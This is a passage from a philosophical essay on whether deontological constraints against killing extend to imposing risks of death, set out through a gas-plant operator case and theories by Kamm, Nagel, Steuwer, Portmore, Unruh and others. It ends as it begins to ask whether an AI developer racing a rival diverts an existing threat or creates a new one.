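### Endangering someone to make him safer

In the same-victim version, the bystander would have no reason to close the vent, because the rival operator would then expose him to a 5 in 100 chance of death instead of the 1 in 100 chance he has now.

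Kamm states the paradox in terms of harming one person "who would otherwise be alright". The bystander in this version would not otherwise be alright, so her argument doesn't apply to him directly, and it is hard to see how to adapt it. A rule that lets the operator vent doesn't make the bystander someone whom people may endanger for the good of others, because venting is for his own good. If his standing made it wrong for her to vent, he would be in greater danger, which was also the problem with the multiplicative model.

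Kamm comes closest to such cases when she discusses Guido Pincione's proposal about when someone may turn a trolley. His first condition is that turning it improves each person's chance of survival, judged before anyone knows which track he will be on. His second, taken from Kamm's principle, concerns how the death comes about, and it still rules out pushing a man off a bridge. So on this proposal, improving everyone's chances is not enough to justify killing someone. Kamm agrees that a choice between killing one person and saving five raises a problem that a choice between saving one and saving five does not.

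That doesn't count against venting in the same-victim version, because Pincione's chances are better only for people who don't know where they will be. Suppose the bystander and the five others in the different-victim version didn't know which of them would stand by the vent. Each would prefer a policy of venting, because it lowers his chance of death from 5 in 600 to 1 in 600. The same reasoning would allow Ana to kill, since it would lower each person's chance of being killed from 5 in 6 to 1 in 6. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, accepts a similar conclusion, arguing that self-interested people behind such a veil of ignorance would endorse killing one to save five. A defender of inviolability must reject that conclusion, but she can still approve of venting in the same-victim version, where everyone knows who is at risk and that person is safer if the operator vents.

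The bystander may still have other complaints. If the operator had time to ask him and didn't, she made a decision that was his to make, which matters a great deal if people have the authority over their own bodies that Burri describes. If he refused, she should probably respect his refusal, even if it was foolish. If she could have stopped the rival by exposing him to a risk of only 1 in 1,000, he can object to the extra risk. But these complaints only require her to ask him first and to use the safest method she has, so they don't rule out replacing a larger risk to him with a smaller one.

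An act often makes most people safer but not everyone. Suppose that 10,000 people live near the plant. The rival would expose 9,900 of them to a 5 per cent risk of death, while the operator would expose all 10,000 to a 1 per cent risk. Venting reduces the expected number of deaths from 495 to 100. But 100 people would otherwise be in no danger, and we should expect one of them to die. They have the same complaint as the bystander in the different-victim version, and the fact that their neighbours are safer does not answer it. Burri discusses a real case from the Second World War, in which a government could redirect bombs, increasing the risk to some of its people to reduce the risk to others. She treats it as a possible exception to the rule against harming innocent people without their consent.

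### Victims nobody can name

Even when everyone becomes safer, venting may kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose the rival would expose all 10,000 residents to a 5 per cent risk, and the operator would instead expose them all to a 1 per cent risk. Expected deaths fall from 500 to 100. If the rival's gas is only a stronger dose of hers, anyone frail enough to die from her gas would also have died from his. But if the two risks are independent, she kills about 95 people who would have survived his gas and saves about 495 who would have died from it.

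In hindsight, this looks like a different-victim case in which 95 people died so that 495 others could live. But when she acted, nobody could have known who the 95 would be. She could truthfully have told every resident that venting made them safer, so she was not endangering any of them merely for the good of the rest. She could not have given the 95 this justification if she had known who they were.

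This makes the operator's ignorance very important. Suppose a quick blood test would show who would die from each gas. If she tested everyone, she would learn who the 95 were and would no longer be permitted to vent, so about 500 people would die instead of 100. Each resident therefore has reason to hope that she doesn't run the test. This recalls Tarsney's objection to constraints that people can escape by avoiding information. But she isn't avoiding it to anyone's disadvantage if every resident, knowing only what the operator knows, would ask her not to look. If she could use the results to evacuate the 95 before venting, however, she ought to run the test.

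Ignorance is a worse excuse in the different-victim version, because the victim's standing can't depend on whether the operator knows who he is. Suppose she knows that one of a hundred strangers is standing by the vent, but not which one. None of them is otherwise in danger. For all she knows, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from her gas, while each of the five people she would protect faces a risk of 1 in 100. If she compares these individual risks one at a time, she may vent. But if she looked out of the window, she would learn that a particular man has a 1 in 100 chance of being killed for other people's benefit, and she would have to stop.

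## Do explanations based on the agent extend to risk?

If the operator vents, she is the one who endangers the bystander. Many people would mention this fact first if asked why she shouldn't vent, but it has no special role in explanations based on the bystander's standing. Agent-based explanations start from it, and they have to show why it matters so much that the act is hers and whether this still matters when she will probably harm nobody.

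### Aiming at harm

Before Nagel turned to inviolability, he explained the wrong by what an agent aims at. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, gives a case based on one of Nagel's. A man is driving an injured stranger to hospital when his car breaks down. A woman in a nearby house has a car, but the blood on the man's hands frightens her and she locks herself in a room with the keys. He could bring her out by twisting her grandchild's arm until the child screams. He should not do it, even though the stranger is in far more pain than the child would be. Suppose instead that his car is working and he sees the woman herself about to twist the child's arm. He isn't required to delay the trip to stop her.

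Nagel's explanation is that our intentions guide what we do, and evil should repel us rather than guide us. If the driver twists the child's arm, he needs her to be in pain, so he takes her scream only as a sign that the plan is working. If he drives past, he can wish that nobody would hurt her. Steuwer refines this with an idea from defenders of double effect, who hold that harm we intend is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. It matters whether the agent has a justification that doesn't depend on the harm, not whether his motives are good. A driver who leaves the child to her grandmother because he hates children still has such a justification, since he is taking someone to hospital.

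Nagel explains the constraint against killing as a constraint against intending harm, whether as an end or as a means. A plant operator who vents gas that might kill a bystander need not intend to harm him, since her plan works just as well if the wind carries the gas away. Nagel's constraint therefore doesn't forbid her to vent, and it wouldn't forbid her even if the gas were certain to kill him, provided that his death was only a side effect. Most of the risks people impose on one another, such as those from driving or dumping chemicals, are also side effects.

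A low probability of success doesn't excuse someone who aims at harm. A poor marksman who fires at a man a mile away, hoping to kill him, is guided by evil as much as a good marksman would be. Nagel's explanation therefore covers attempts to kill, however unlikely to succeed, but leaves out most of what we ordinarily call imposing a risk.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that the five other operators will stop only if the bystander is really in danger, although they don't care whether he dies. The first operator then aims to endanger him while hoping that he survives. If he protests that he is in danger, his protest is evidence for her that the plan is working, much as the child's scream would be. But she aims at an evil only if being in danger is itself an evil. Finkelstein would say that it is, because she thinks risks are harms, while Perry would deny it.

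Smith's example of a man who plays low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour to earn a slice of toast is also a problem for Nagel's explanation. The man would be just as happy if the gun were unloaded, so he isn't aiming at harm. If the constraint forbids only aiming at harm, it is hard to see how he differs from someone who risks harming a neighbour by using a toaster.

### Complaints against the agent

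Steuwer's own explanation, which he also defends in *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023), concerns the relation between an agent and the people her act affects. On this view, each of us has a special responsibility for our own life, and therefore for what we do with it. Someone who saw her acts as just some causes among others could not make sense of remorse. Other people have the same responsibility for their own lives, and a killer takes over a decision about someone else's life. Steuwer borrows Ronald Dworkin's comparison with swimmers in separate lanes, who may sometimes have to leave their lane to help someone but have a stricter duty not to get in another swimmer's way.

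Ana therefore has a different relation to the sixth person than to the five. The sixth person can complain that she would kill him. The five can make that complaint against their killers, but they can complain only that Ana would fail to save them. Steuwer thinks a complaint about not being saved is less serious, so Ana must not kill the sixth person.

Steuwer's account helps answer the objection that agent-based explanations are self-absorbed. If Ana refused only to keep her hands clean, she would have the same reason not to kill someone who wanted to die. But on Steuwer's account, such a person may have no complaint.

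Kamm's case of a bomber who can stop her bomb from killing five people only by killing someone else is harder, because it seems that all six could complain that she would kill them. Steuwer replies with a case in which someone has stabbed a man who will bleed to death in half an hour, and is now deciding whether to give him first aid. Because the stabbing is over, she lets him die if she does nothing, as a stranger standing beside her would. Likewise, the bomber now has a choice between killing one person and letting five die.

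The bomber owes the five more than a stranger does, because she put them in danger. But Steuwer argues that special obligations of this kind don't entitle anyone to harm a third person. Someone who manages a waiting list for kidneys may not move her partner up the list, however much she owes him. Steuwer also thinks the bomber should ask what to do now rather than how many people she will turn out to have killed, since the second question is about her moral record.

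### Who can complain about a risk?

If the gas misses the bystander, the operator has not killed him, so any complaint he has must be about the risk. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, Steuwer asks who can make such a complaint under contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our acts to each person they affect.

He imagines a US president defending a policy that will kill one Californian. She might address the victim by name. She might address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", a particular person whom nobody has identified. Or she might address whoever turns out to die, when chance has yet to settle who that will be. Steuwer thinks the first two speeches are equally good, because a name adds nothing of moral importance, but that the third isn't addressed to any particular person. When chance will settle who dies, the only complaints belong to the particular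 people at risk, and we should discount each complaint by that person's objective chance of death. (An objective chance is a real feature of the world, not a measure of what someone knows.)

He supports this with a case in which a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical into the water. The chemical gives each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. With 40 million residents, the chance that someone in the state dies is about 63 per cent. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance that someone dies is just over 1 per cent. If the complaint belonged to whoever turned out to die, the state government might be forbidden to release the chemical while each county, or each local authority in the larger counties, was permitted to, even though every resident would face the same risk either way.

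Steuwer developed this view of risk separately from his account of constraints, but we can combine them. Suppose it really is a matter of chance whether the gas kills the bystander. He is a particular person with a 1 in 100 chance of death, so his complaint is a hundredth as strong as the sixth person's complaint against Ana. Each of the five people the operator could protect can complain only that she didn't spare them a risk of the same size. The bystander's complaint is stronger than any of theirs, so the operator is not permitted to vent the gas.

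If the five will certainly die unless she vents, the answer depends on how much worse killing is than failing to save, which K again represents. The bystander's complaint has a weight of K × 0.01, and the complaint of each of the five has a weight of 1, so she may vent if K is less than 100. This applies the multiplicative model to one pair of people at a time.

The result changes if the gas kills only people with a rare inherited condition. Steuwer distinguishes luckless victims, who had a real chance of escaping harm, from doomed victims, who never did. A bystander with the condition is doomed, so his complaint keeps its full weight even if, on the operator's evidence, he has a 99 per cent chance of survival.

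This matters for the case in which venting makes all 10,000 residents safer but kills about 95 people who would have survived the rival's gas. It seemed that the operator could vent as long as nobody knew who those people were. But if inherited traits determine who dies, Steuwer's view gives each of the 95 a full complaint even when nobody can identify them. He compares a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases, without knowing who has which. Steuwer thinks the doctor would be deceiving herself if she concluded that the patients' interests agree because their prospects look the same, since she knows that the treatment will help one and harm the other.

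The comparison is a good one, but the conclusion is hard to accept. If the 95 complaints prevail, the operator must leave every resident in greater danger, although all of them would have asked her to vent. Whether she may vent the gas would then depend on whether it kills by chance or through hidden biology, and she may be unable to find out which. If the world is deterministic, it may also seem that nobody is ever merely unlucky, and that every careful driver who eventually hits a pedestrian had doomed him when she set out. Some philosophers reply that there can be objective chances even in a deterministic world.

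Steuwer also restricts his claim about killing to killing that is intended or used as a means, in order to stay neutral about whether one may turn a trolley. As it stands, his account of constraints therefore doesn't cover the operator. One could drop the restriction, since the bystander can complain that the operator endangered him whether or not she used him. But the account would still depend on the difference between doing and allowing harm, and Unruh notes in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that it is unclear how this difference applies to risk, especially when people offset the risks they impose.

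### Is there a paradox to solve?

Ulrike Heuer argued in 2011 that the paradox of deontology is not strictly a paradox. She distinguishes the question of why we may not kill one person to save more lives from that of why we may not violate a constraint to reduce violations of it. She thinks constraints are surprisingly easy to explain in the case of promises. Constraints against killing are difficult to explain, which she attributes to the ethics of killing, not to the idea of a constraint.

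Promises cause less trouble. If a man promises to help Petunia paint her house, he owes the help to her. He did not make the promise to reduce the number of broken promises in the world, so it is not odd for him to keep it even when breaking it would lead two other people to keep theirs.

If Heuer is right, we have to decide whether there is an agent-relative constraint against imposing risk by asking why imposing a risk is wrong, not whether constraints in general make sense. Perhaps the operator owes care to the people near her plant in much the way that the man owes help to Petunia. Then her duty to take care with the bystander would be no more puzzling than his duty to keep his own promise. But if risks are wrong only because they may lead to deaths, a constraint against imposing them is puzzling in whatever way the constraint against killing is.

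As Steuwer reports, Heuer also accepts that constraints don't apply when an agent would otherwise commit more violations herself. So Heuer would not argue that a constraint forbids the bomber from killing the sixth person.

### Not killing as a goal

The agent-based explanation that extends most easily to risk treats not killing as one of an agent's goals. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore contrasts this teleological approach with the view that constraints limit what people may do in pursuit of *any* goal. On his approach, each agent should have several goals, including reducing the risk that anyone is murdered and reducing the risk that she herself commits murder. She may perform an act only if no alternative has a prospect she ought to prefer. An act's prospect is the set of ways the world might go if she performs it, each with its objective probability.

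In one of Portmore's examples, someone has promised to help a friend move house. Portmore thinks the promiser may break the promise if this would halve the risk of someone's being murdered, or reduce by a tenth the risk that he himself will commit murder. Since risk is already part of the goals, Portmore needs no separate theory to explain how a constraint against killing applies to acts that might kill.

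A defender of absolute constraints could try to match this by including the probabilities in the description of the forbidden act. Portmore considers a rule that permits an act with a chance *n* of murdering someone only if it saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. Suppose Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya, a bystander. The rule forbids this because she would need to save at least 500. A rule of this kind is absolute in form but gives the same verdicts as a multiplicative model on which one murder outweighs up to 1,000 lives.

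Portmore objects that such a rule is unnecessary. Defenders of constraints already have to say that people should care about keeping promises and saving lives. Otherwise they can't explain why someone should regret having to break a promise, or why she should save a life when no constraint is at stake. Portmore argues that once they accept these goals, weighing them gives all the right verdicts.

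Portmore also argues that there may be no fact about whether an act would have broken a plain rule against murder. Suppose a demon offers Parisa a fair coin. If she tosses it, heads will save lives and tails will end them. She declines. Portmore thinks there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, and so no fact about whether tossing it would have been murder. But there is a fact about the prospect of tossing it, which Parisa can compare with the prospect of declining. This is a good argument for judging acts by their risks, but a weaker one for goals in particular, because there would also be a fact about whether tossing the coin would have broken a constraint against imposing a 50 per cent risk of death.

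Whether Portmore's approach protects the operator's bystander depends on how we describe the agent's goal. Portmore uses "murder" for deliberately doing something that causes lethal harm to an innocent person without his consent, except when this is needed to protect others from that person. This definition covers lethal harm caused as a side effect. But Portmore also discusses treating people as mere means, which requires the agent to make use of them. If her goal were only to avoid killing people as mere means, the bystander would be as unprotected as on Nagel's account.

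The wider goal gives deontologists a quantity to minimise, which Tenenbaum said they lack. But if the operator gives extra weight to the risk that she herself kills someone, same-victim cases are again a problem, as they were for the multiplicative model.

Portmore's discussion of using people suggests a remedy. On his account, someone can reasonably refuse to be used if he threatens nobody and has at least as much at stake as anyone who would benefit. In the same-victim version, the bystander himself has the most to gain from venting, so he seems unable to reasonably refuse. If the operator's goal were to avoid imposing risks that people could reasonably refuse, she could vent.

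A theory like Portmore's needs to appeal to the agent's own goals, though some critics find any such appeal self-indulgent. Emet shows why in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*. Suppose that Ana may not kill one person to stop Ben from killing two, and that Ben may not kill one to stop Ana from killing two. A single ranking of outcomes would have to put Ana's one killing below Ben's two, and Ben's one killing below Ana's two. That is impossible if two killings by either of them are worse than one by the same person. So the ranking must differ between Ana and Ben.

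Emet thinks the constraint really rests on the respect we owe the victim. Portmore replies that this respect can be what makes Ana's ranking correct. The reason she should care especially about not killing people is what people are, not what killing would do to her record. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle how quickly her concern should fall as the probability of killing falls. Portmore needs the agent to compare prospects, but he could let her do so without giving a 1 in 100 chance of killing exactly a hundredth of the weight of a certain killing.

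### Must a constraint be agent-relative?

Explanations like these seem to lead to agent-relative constraints. Although Steuwer says that his account isn't "agent-relative" in Kamm's sense, because it doesn't give each agent the goal of minimising her own violations, Ana must still respond to the complaints that people have against *her*, so the resulting constraint is agent-relative in the sense that matters here. De Kenessey's *Two concepts of directed obligation* similarly describes one kind of duty owed to another person as a constraint that gives the agent an agent-relative reason.

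*Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* defends an alternative that Tom Dougherty proposed in 2013. Like Bruns's constraint, the alternative gives everyone the aim that nobody kill one person to stop others from killing more people.

For risk, the matching agent-neutral rule would be that everyone should ensure that nobody imposes a risk on one person to stop others from imposing more. This rule differs from an agent-relative one in what other people have reason to do. Suppose a passer-by can shut off the operator's gas before it reaches the bystander, but the operator's five colleagues will go ahead if he does. Under the neutral rule, he has reason to shut it off. If the constraint is agent-relative, he might leave it alone and be glad that five people are safer, even though the operator acted wrongly.

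An essay titled *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* calls these attitudes "robust" and "quiet" deontology. Robust deontologists want other people to respect constraints. Quiet deontologists may hope that other people break them when this saves lives, and so, oddly, regret it when someone does the right thing. The robust attitude also faces an objection. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) argues against requiring everyone to prefer an outcome in which five murders go ahead to one in which somebody commits a single murder to prevent them. Suppose that venting would spare a million people the risk that it imposes on one bystander. If the constraint still held, robust deontology would require everyone, including the million, to want the operator to refuse.

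Kieran Setiya, who accepts a similar neutral aim for killing, admits that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer that someone else break a promise rather than that we do. Portmore also asks why the same isn't true of killing.

Hammerton rejects the neutral view, but he also argues that agent-relative constraints are a problem for deontology. He thinks a deontologist who spells out her constraints will end up with a form of agent-relative consequentialism, a theory that sometimes fails to tell people what to do, or an implausible ban on adding up harms to different people. Portmore accepts the first result because he thinks a theory can be both deontological and consequentialist. Steuwer's comparison of complaints one pair at a time seems closer to the third. Applied to risk, it ignores how many people venting would protect, and so does Thomson's comparison of individual losses.

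### Evidence from ordinary judgement

Much of this debate appeals to what people ordinarily think. Hammerton calls commonsense morality an important but fallible test of a theory, and *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (2009) examines commonsense constraints in light of the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists. Experiments could make such appeals more reliable, but a study that asked only about acts certain to kill would not settle what people think about risk.

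A more useful experiment would give different groups the plant case with every risk set at certainty, 1 in 100 or one in a million. Each version would have five potential victims on one side and one on the other. Equally frequent objections to venting in each group would fit the multiplicative model. If the objections disappeared when the risks were small, that would fit a risk threshold, although it might only show that people find tiny probabilities hard to take seriously. Varying whether the operator needs the bystander to breathe the gas would test Nagel's explanation. Asking people both what a stranger at the controls ought to do and what they hope she will do would help to separate agent-neutral from agent-relative constraints. These results could not show that the constraint is justified, but they could undermine a theory supported mainly by its match with ordinary judgement.

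| Account | Does it cover side-effect risk? | Is the resulting constraint agent-relative? |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel: do not aim at evil | No, though it covers intended harm at any probability | Yes |
| Steuwer: the victim's complaint against the agent | Not as stated, but it could if it dropped the limit to intended killing and killing as a means | Yes |
| Heuer: explain each constraint by the kind of act it forbids | Only if there is a separate explanation of why imposing risk is wrong | Yes, except when the agent would otherwise commit more violations herself |
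| Portmore: each agent's goal of not killing | Yes, unless the goal is only to avoid killing people as mere means | Yes |
| Dougherty: nobody should kill to prevent more killings | Only if we extend the rule from killing to imposing risk | No |

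## Is letting others impose a risk as bad as imposing it oneself?

If the operator refuses to vent, she lets her colleagues impose a 1 in 100 risk of death on each of five people. Suppose that letting someone else impose a risk were as wrong as imposing it oneself. The operator would then commit five violations by refusing and one by venting. Even if each agent had to consider only her own violations, the operator would have to vent, because she could not avoid violations altogether and would commit fewer by venting.

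The paradox of deontology therefore depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Without that distinction, K would be 1, and an agent who minimised her own violations would also minimise all the violations she could affect.

Even this distinction is incomplete. In an example of Philippa Foot's, a driver can reach a beach in time to save five people from the tide only by running over a person on a narrow path. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) repeats Shelly Kagan's point that running the person over would also actively benefit the five, so a rule that compares only doing harm with allowing harm doesn't explain why the driver must stop. We must add that the reason against harming one person is stronger than the reason for benefiting another by the same amount. Like the driver, the operator would actively protect five people by venting, so K has to cover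 both claims.

The distinction between doing and allowing concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when unjustified. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do so, finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems no better than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains how Warren Quinn's view allows for this. The police need less justification than other citizens for entering a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Likewise, an operator who lets her colleagues endanger five people because it amuses her may be as bad as they are, but venting gas at someone could still need far more justification than failing to stop her colleagues.

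### Where the line falls

Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how the agent affects the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm if she starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would have stopped. She allows harm if she removes something that would have stopped the sequence, or fails to stop it herself. Quinn focused on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If it is an action, she does harm, and if it is an inaction, she usually allows it. Quinn argued that if people were permitted to injure or kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than the victim would lose, no one would have a real say over their own body.

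Fiona Woollard asked what makes an agent's behaviour part of one of Foot's sequences. On her account, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of suitable facts leads from the agent's behaviour to an effect on the victim's body or belongings. "She pushed the rock" is a suitable fact, but "she did not catch the rock" normally isn't. Woollard thinks a person's body truly belongs to him only if others may not intrude on it and he need not always put it at their service. The first condition supports constraints against doing harm, and the second supports permissions to allow it.

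These accounts describe harms that occur. If the operator's gas drifts away, no chain of events has reached the bystander's body. Quinn's argument is easier to extend to risk, since if others may endanger a person whenever it benefits them on balance, he also lacks a say over his own body, even if he is never hurt.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't depend on certainty. Someone who adds poison to a man's meals kills him if he dies, even if there was a 20 per cent chance that he would survive. Unruh compares pushing a boulder that may roll down a slope and crush someone with failing to stop a boulder that is already rolling and is equally likely to crush someone. She thinks the reason against pushing is stronger at any probability, and treats certain harm as the special case where the probability is 1. Some public policies seem to rely on a similar judgement. Hourdequin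 (*Doing, Allowing, and Precaution*, 2007) observes that people generally think it worse to pollute the air with chemicals that trigger asthma than to leave natural pollen in it.

### Four things an agent can do to a risk

Foot's four relations to a sequence can be adapted to risk if raising a risk takes the place of keeping a sequence going. In each case below, the bystander's chance of death is 1 in 100 higher than if the operator had behaved differently.

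| What the operator does | His risk otherwise | His risk as a result | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a risk: she vents gas towards him | 0 | 1 in 100 | Doing |
| Raises a risk: she opens wider a valve that a colleague has opened | 2 in 100 | 3 in 100 | Doing |
| Removes a barrier: she takes down a screen that blocks some of a colleague's gas | 2 in 100 | 3 in 100 | Allowing |
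| Fails to reduce a risk: she leaves off a fan that would disperse some of a colleague's gas | 2 in 100 | 3 in 100 | Allowing |

Raising a risk seems as hard to justify as starting one, because the bystander loses the same chance of survival. But it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the operator killed him. If he dies after she opens the valve wider, there is a two in three chance that he would have died anyway, assuming that the extra gas doesn't prevent any death the first opening would have caused. Unruh gives the example of a driver who speeds up near a pedestrian already in danger from a slippery road. She points out that a constraint with a risk threshold can't explain why this is wrong if the pedestrian's risk was already above the threshold.

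Philosophers disagree most about cases of removing a barrier. If a man's enemy pulls away a net that firefighters have placed under him as he falls, the enemy seems to kill him. If someone phones her accountant to cancel a payment that would have saved a village, she seems only to let people die. Jeff McMahan thinks the difference depends on who provided the protection, whether it needs more from that person, and whether it is already working. On his account, the operator allows harm if the screen is her own and she has to keep holding it up, but does harm if the bystander built it and it stands by itself. Samuel Rickless counts all such cases as allowing harm, while Quinn counts them all as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a third category, and think an agent must make a greater sacrifice to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but a smaller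 one than to avoid doing harm. An intermediate weight seems sensible when it is unclear whose barrier it is. However, the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier inside the gun, so removing a barrier can't always be a minor matter.

All four cases also require a baseline. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72 per cent of people preferred a treatment plan that would save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble on saving all of them. Only 22 per cent chose the same plan when the experimenters said instead that 400 would die under it. Some philosophers suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing rests on the same confusion between losses and missed gains. Kamm replies with the case of a driver taking five healthy people to get an antidote before venomous snakes reach their town. He may not run over a healthy person in the road, although the five, like that person,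 stand to lose lives they now have. She takes the baseline to be what would happen if the agent did not intervene, and the table uses the same baseline for the first three cases.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the distinction leads to absurdity once we consider the distant effects of ordinary acts. Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket and slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person will affect other people's journeys and conceptions in turn. Some of these new people will cause fatal accidents, while other fatal accidents will not happen because the people who would have caused them were never born. Over time, the drive may cause and prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths. The problem about making toast concerned very small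 risks, whereas this driver can be almost sure that she will cause deaths.

She has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, but a deontologist doesn't let them cancel out. Suppose the drive causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, and that K is 8. The deaths count as −800 and the rescues as 100, for a total of −700, which the benefits of shopping can't outweigh. If she stays at home, she merely allows whatever happens. Giving extra weight to doing good as well would restore the balance, but MacAskill and Mogensen reject this. If someone has one vial of medicine and can either save one person herself or let a colleague use it to save five, she should plainly let the colleague have it.

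They support the argument by imagining a pair of magic dice. Rolling below the average saves a life, rolling the average or above kills someone, and the person who rolls gets $1. They think a deontologist must refuse to roll. (With two ordinary dice, the chance of killing would be 21 in 36, but refusing also seems right at even odds if the person who might die has nothing to gain.) They conclude that if the standard asymmetries hold, people should do as little as possible, which they offer as a reason to doubt the asymmetries. Sitting still can sometimes count as doing harm rather than allowing it. For example, if an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest, you will suffocate him by staying there. But they regard such cases as unusual, and think that any other way of minimising the harm one does would be almost as unattractive.

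### Foresight and other people's choices

James Lenman held that agents should normally ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that if "foresee" means knowing that the harm will happen, the rule permits recklessness. If it means knowing that the harm's probability is above a fixed threshold, they raise the same objection Barrington raised to risk thresholds, that a small chance of killing a million people matters more than an equal chance of killing one. Adjusting the rule to account for the size of the harm leads back to weighing expected harms.

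This is a good objection to a fixed cutoff, but foresight could matter in another way. Woollard, in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, argues that people can't take every harmful consequence into account, and need to respond only to those with some feature that makes them easy to notice. The woman driving to the shops may know that her trip will lead to deaths somewhere, but she knows nothing that would let her choose a safer time or route, or warn anyone.

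One might also say that the driver doesn't do the later harms, because they result from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. If he refuses, the dictator will buy the same weapons from a competitor. They say he should still refuse, and the natural explanation is that by selling he would take part in the harm, even though someone else would use the weapons.

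The forum essay *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives an opposing example. A driver unknowingly cuts off a bank robber in traffic, which delays his robbery by a few minutes. She has helped to cause that particular robbery, but she has not harmed the people in the bank. Perhaps someone who changes which future accidents happen also does not harm their victims, if similar accidents would have happened anyway. This reasoning is more convincing for robberies than for accidents, however, because a later accident may kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

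### Benefits that make up for the harm

The essay also questions whether the asymmetry between harm and benefit is strong enough for the argument. Having a child causes countless harms and benefits, yet most deontologists permit it. If the lives that an act brings about contain far more good than bad, the good might outweigh the bad even when harms count several times as much. But this objection doesn't apply to the comparison between deaths caused and deaths prevented, because their expected numbers are equal and any K above 1 makes the deaths caused count for more.

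A better reply considers each person's prospects separately. For any particular person, alive now or in the future, the drive seems as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that when an agent's behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, there is no more reason against doing harm than against allowing it. On this view, a chance of death can be offset by an equal chance of rescue for the same person, although saving one person still doesn't make up for killing another.

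MacAskill and Mogensen use a case of Kamm's to reject a similar reply. A town could buy an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances. It still seems wrong to buy it, and they think this holds even if the town wants it only for its efficiency. But the ambulance will at some point meet a particular pedestrian and make his death almost certain for the sake of others. The woman driving to the shops never meets anyone in that position, and neither does anything she sets in motion on her behalf.

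The arms trader case is harder for Unruh's reply to handle. If the dictator will certainly buy the same weapons elsewhere, the sale raises nobody's risk, so there seems to be no extra reason against it. One could say that the trader wrongs the victims by profiting from their murder or by joining the dictator's project. On either explanation, some agent-relative reason against an act would remain when the total risk stays the same. It is less plausible that such a reason forbids an act that makes every potential victim safer, as venting does in the same-victim version of the plant case.

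MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different response. If someone acts to improve the very long-term future, for instance by preventing human extinction, the enormous expected benefits can outweigh the harms she will cause. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that a permissible life would then have to be devoted almost entirely to this aim. The forum essay objects that anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a future full of suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, the same reasoning would forbid such work too. It seems better to limit the asymmetry, as Unruh does, than to leave it unlimited and look for benefits large enough to overcome it.

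### When both sides of the choice are uncertain

The plant operator must choose between starting one risk and failing to reduce five. Whatever she does, she will probably neither kill anyone nor allow anyone to die. But venting still endangers a bystander who was safe, so the distinction between imposing a risk and allowing one survives Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. In the same-victim version, venting makes the bystander safer, and the extra reason against doing harm no longer applies. The reply therefore limits the constraint to fewer acts, but the constraint is just as strong where it does apply.

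The constraint might also be weaker for small risks. On Unruh's principle, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it at the same probability, but she leaves open how much harder. Suppose K is 8 when death is certain but 3 when the risk is 1 in 100. Ana must not kill one person to stop five killings, but the operator may vent to stop five colleagues from venting, because 3 is less than 5. The operator still may not vent to stop two. A smaller K makes the constraint easier to override, but the constraint remains agent-relative as long as K is above 1.

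Uncertainty about the kind of act can weaken the constraint in a similar way. Suppose the operator can stop her five colleagues only by taking down a screen, which would raise the bystander's risk by 1 in 100. She doesn't know whether the screen is his or one she has been holding up herself. K is 8 if it is his and 1 if it is hers. If the two are equally likely, the average is 4.5, which is less than five, so she may take the screen down, although she may not vent gas at him for the same purpose.

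Doubt about what other people will do has the opposite effect. Suppose K is 4 and the operator is certain that her colleagues will go ahead unless she vents. She may vent, because the weighted risk she imposes (4 × 0.01 = 0.04) is smaller than the risk she prevents (5 × 0.01 = 0.05). If there is only a 60 per cent chance that they will go ahead, venting prevents an expected 0.03 deaths instead of 0.05. The weighted risk she imposes is still 0.04, so she must refuse.

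## Does building dangerous AI first divert an existing threat or create a new one?

When the operator vents, she releases gas of her own. Suppose instead that a colleague's gas is already drifting towards a room of five people, each of whom would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying if it arrived. The operator can close a damper in the duct, which will send the gas to a room with one bystander, who will then face that risk instead. Many people who would forbid her to vent would let her close the damper, although either way she endangers one person to protect five.

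An AI developer might accept a strict, agent-relative constraint against endangering people but argue that it may still build a dangerous system before a more reckless rival does, because doing so diverts an existing threat rather than creating a new one.

### Why many people would turn the trolley

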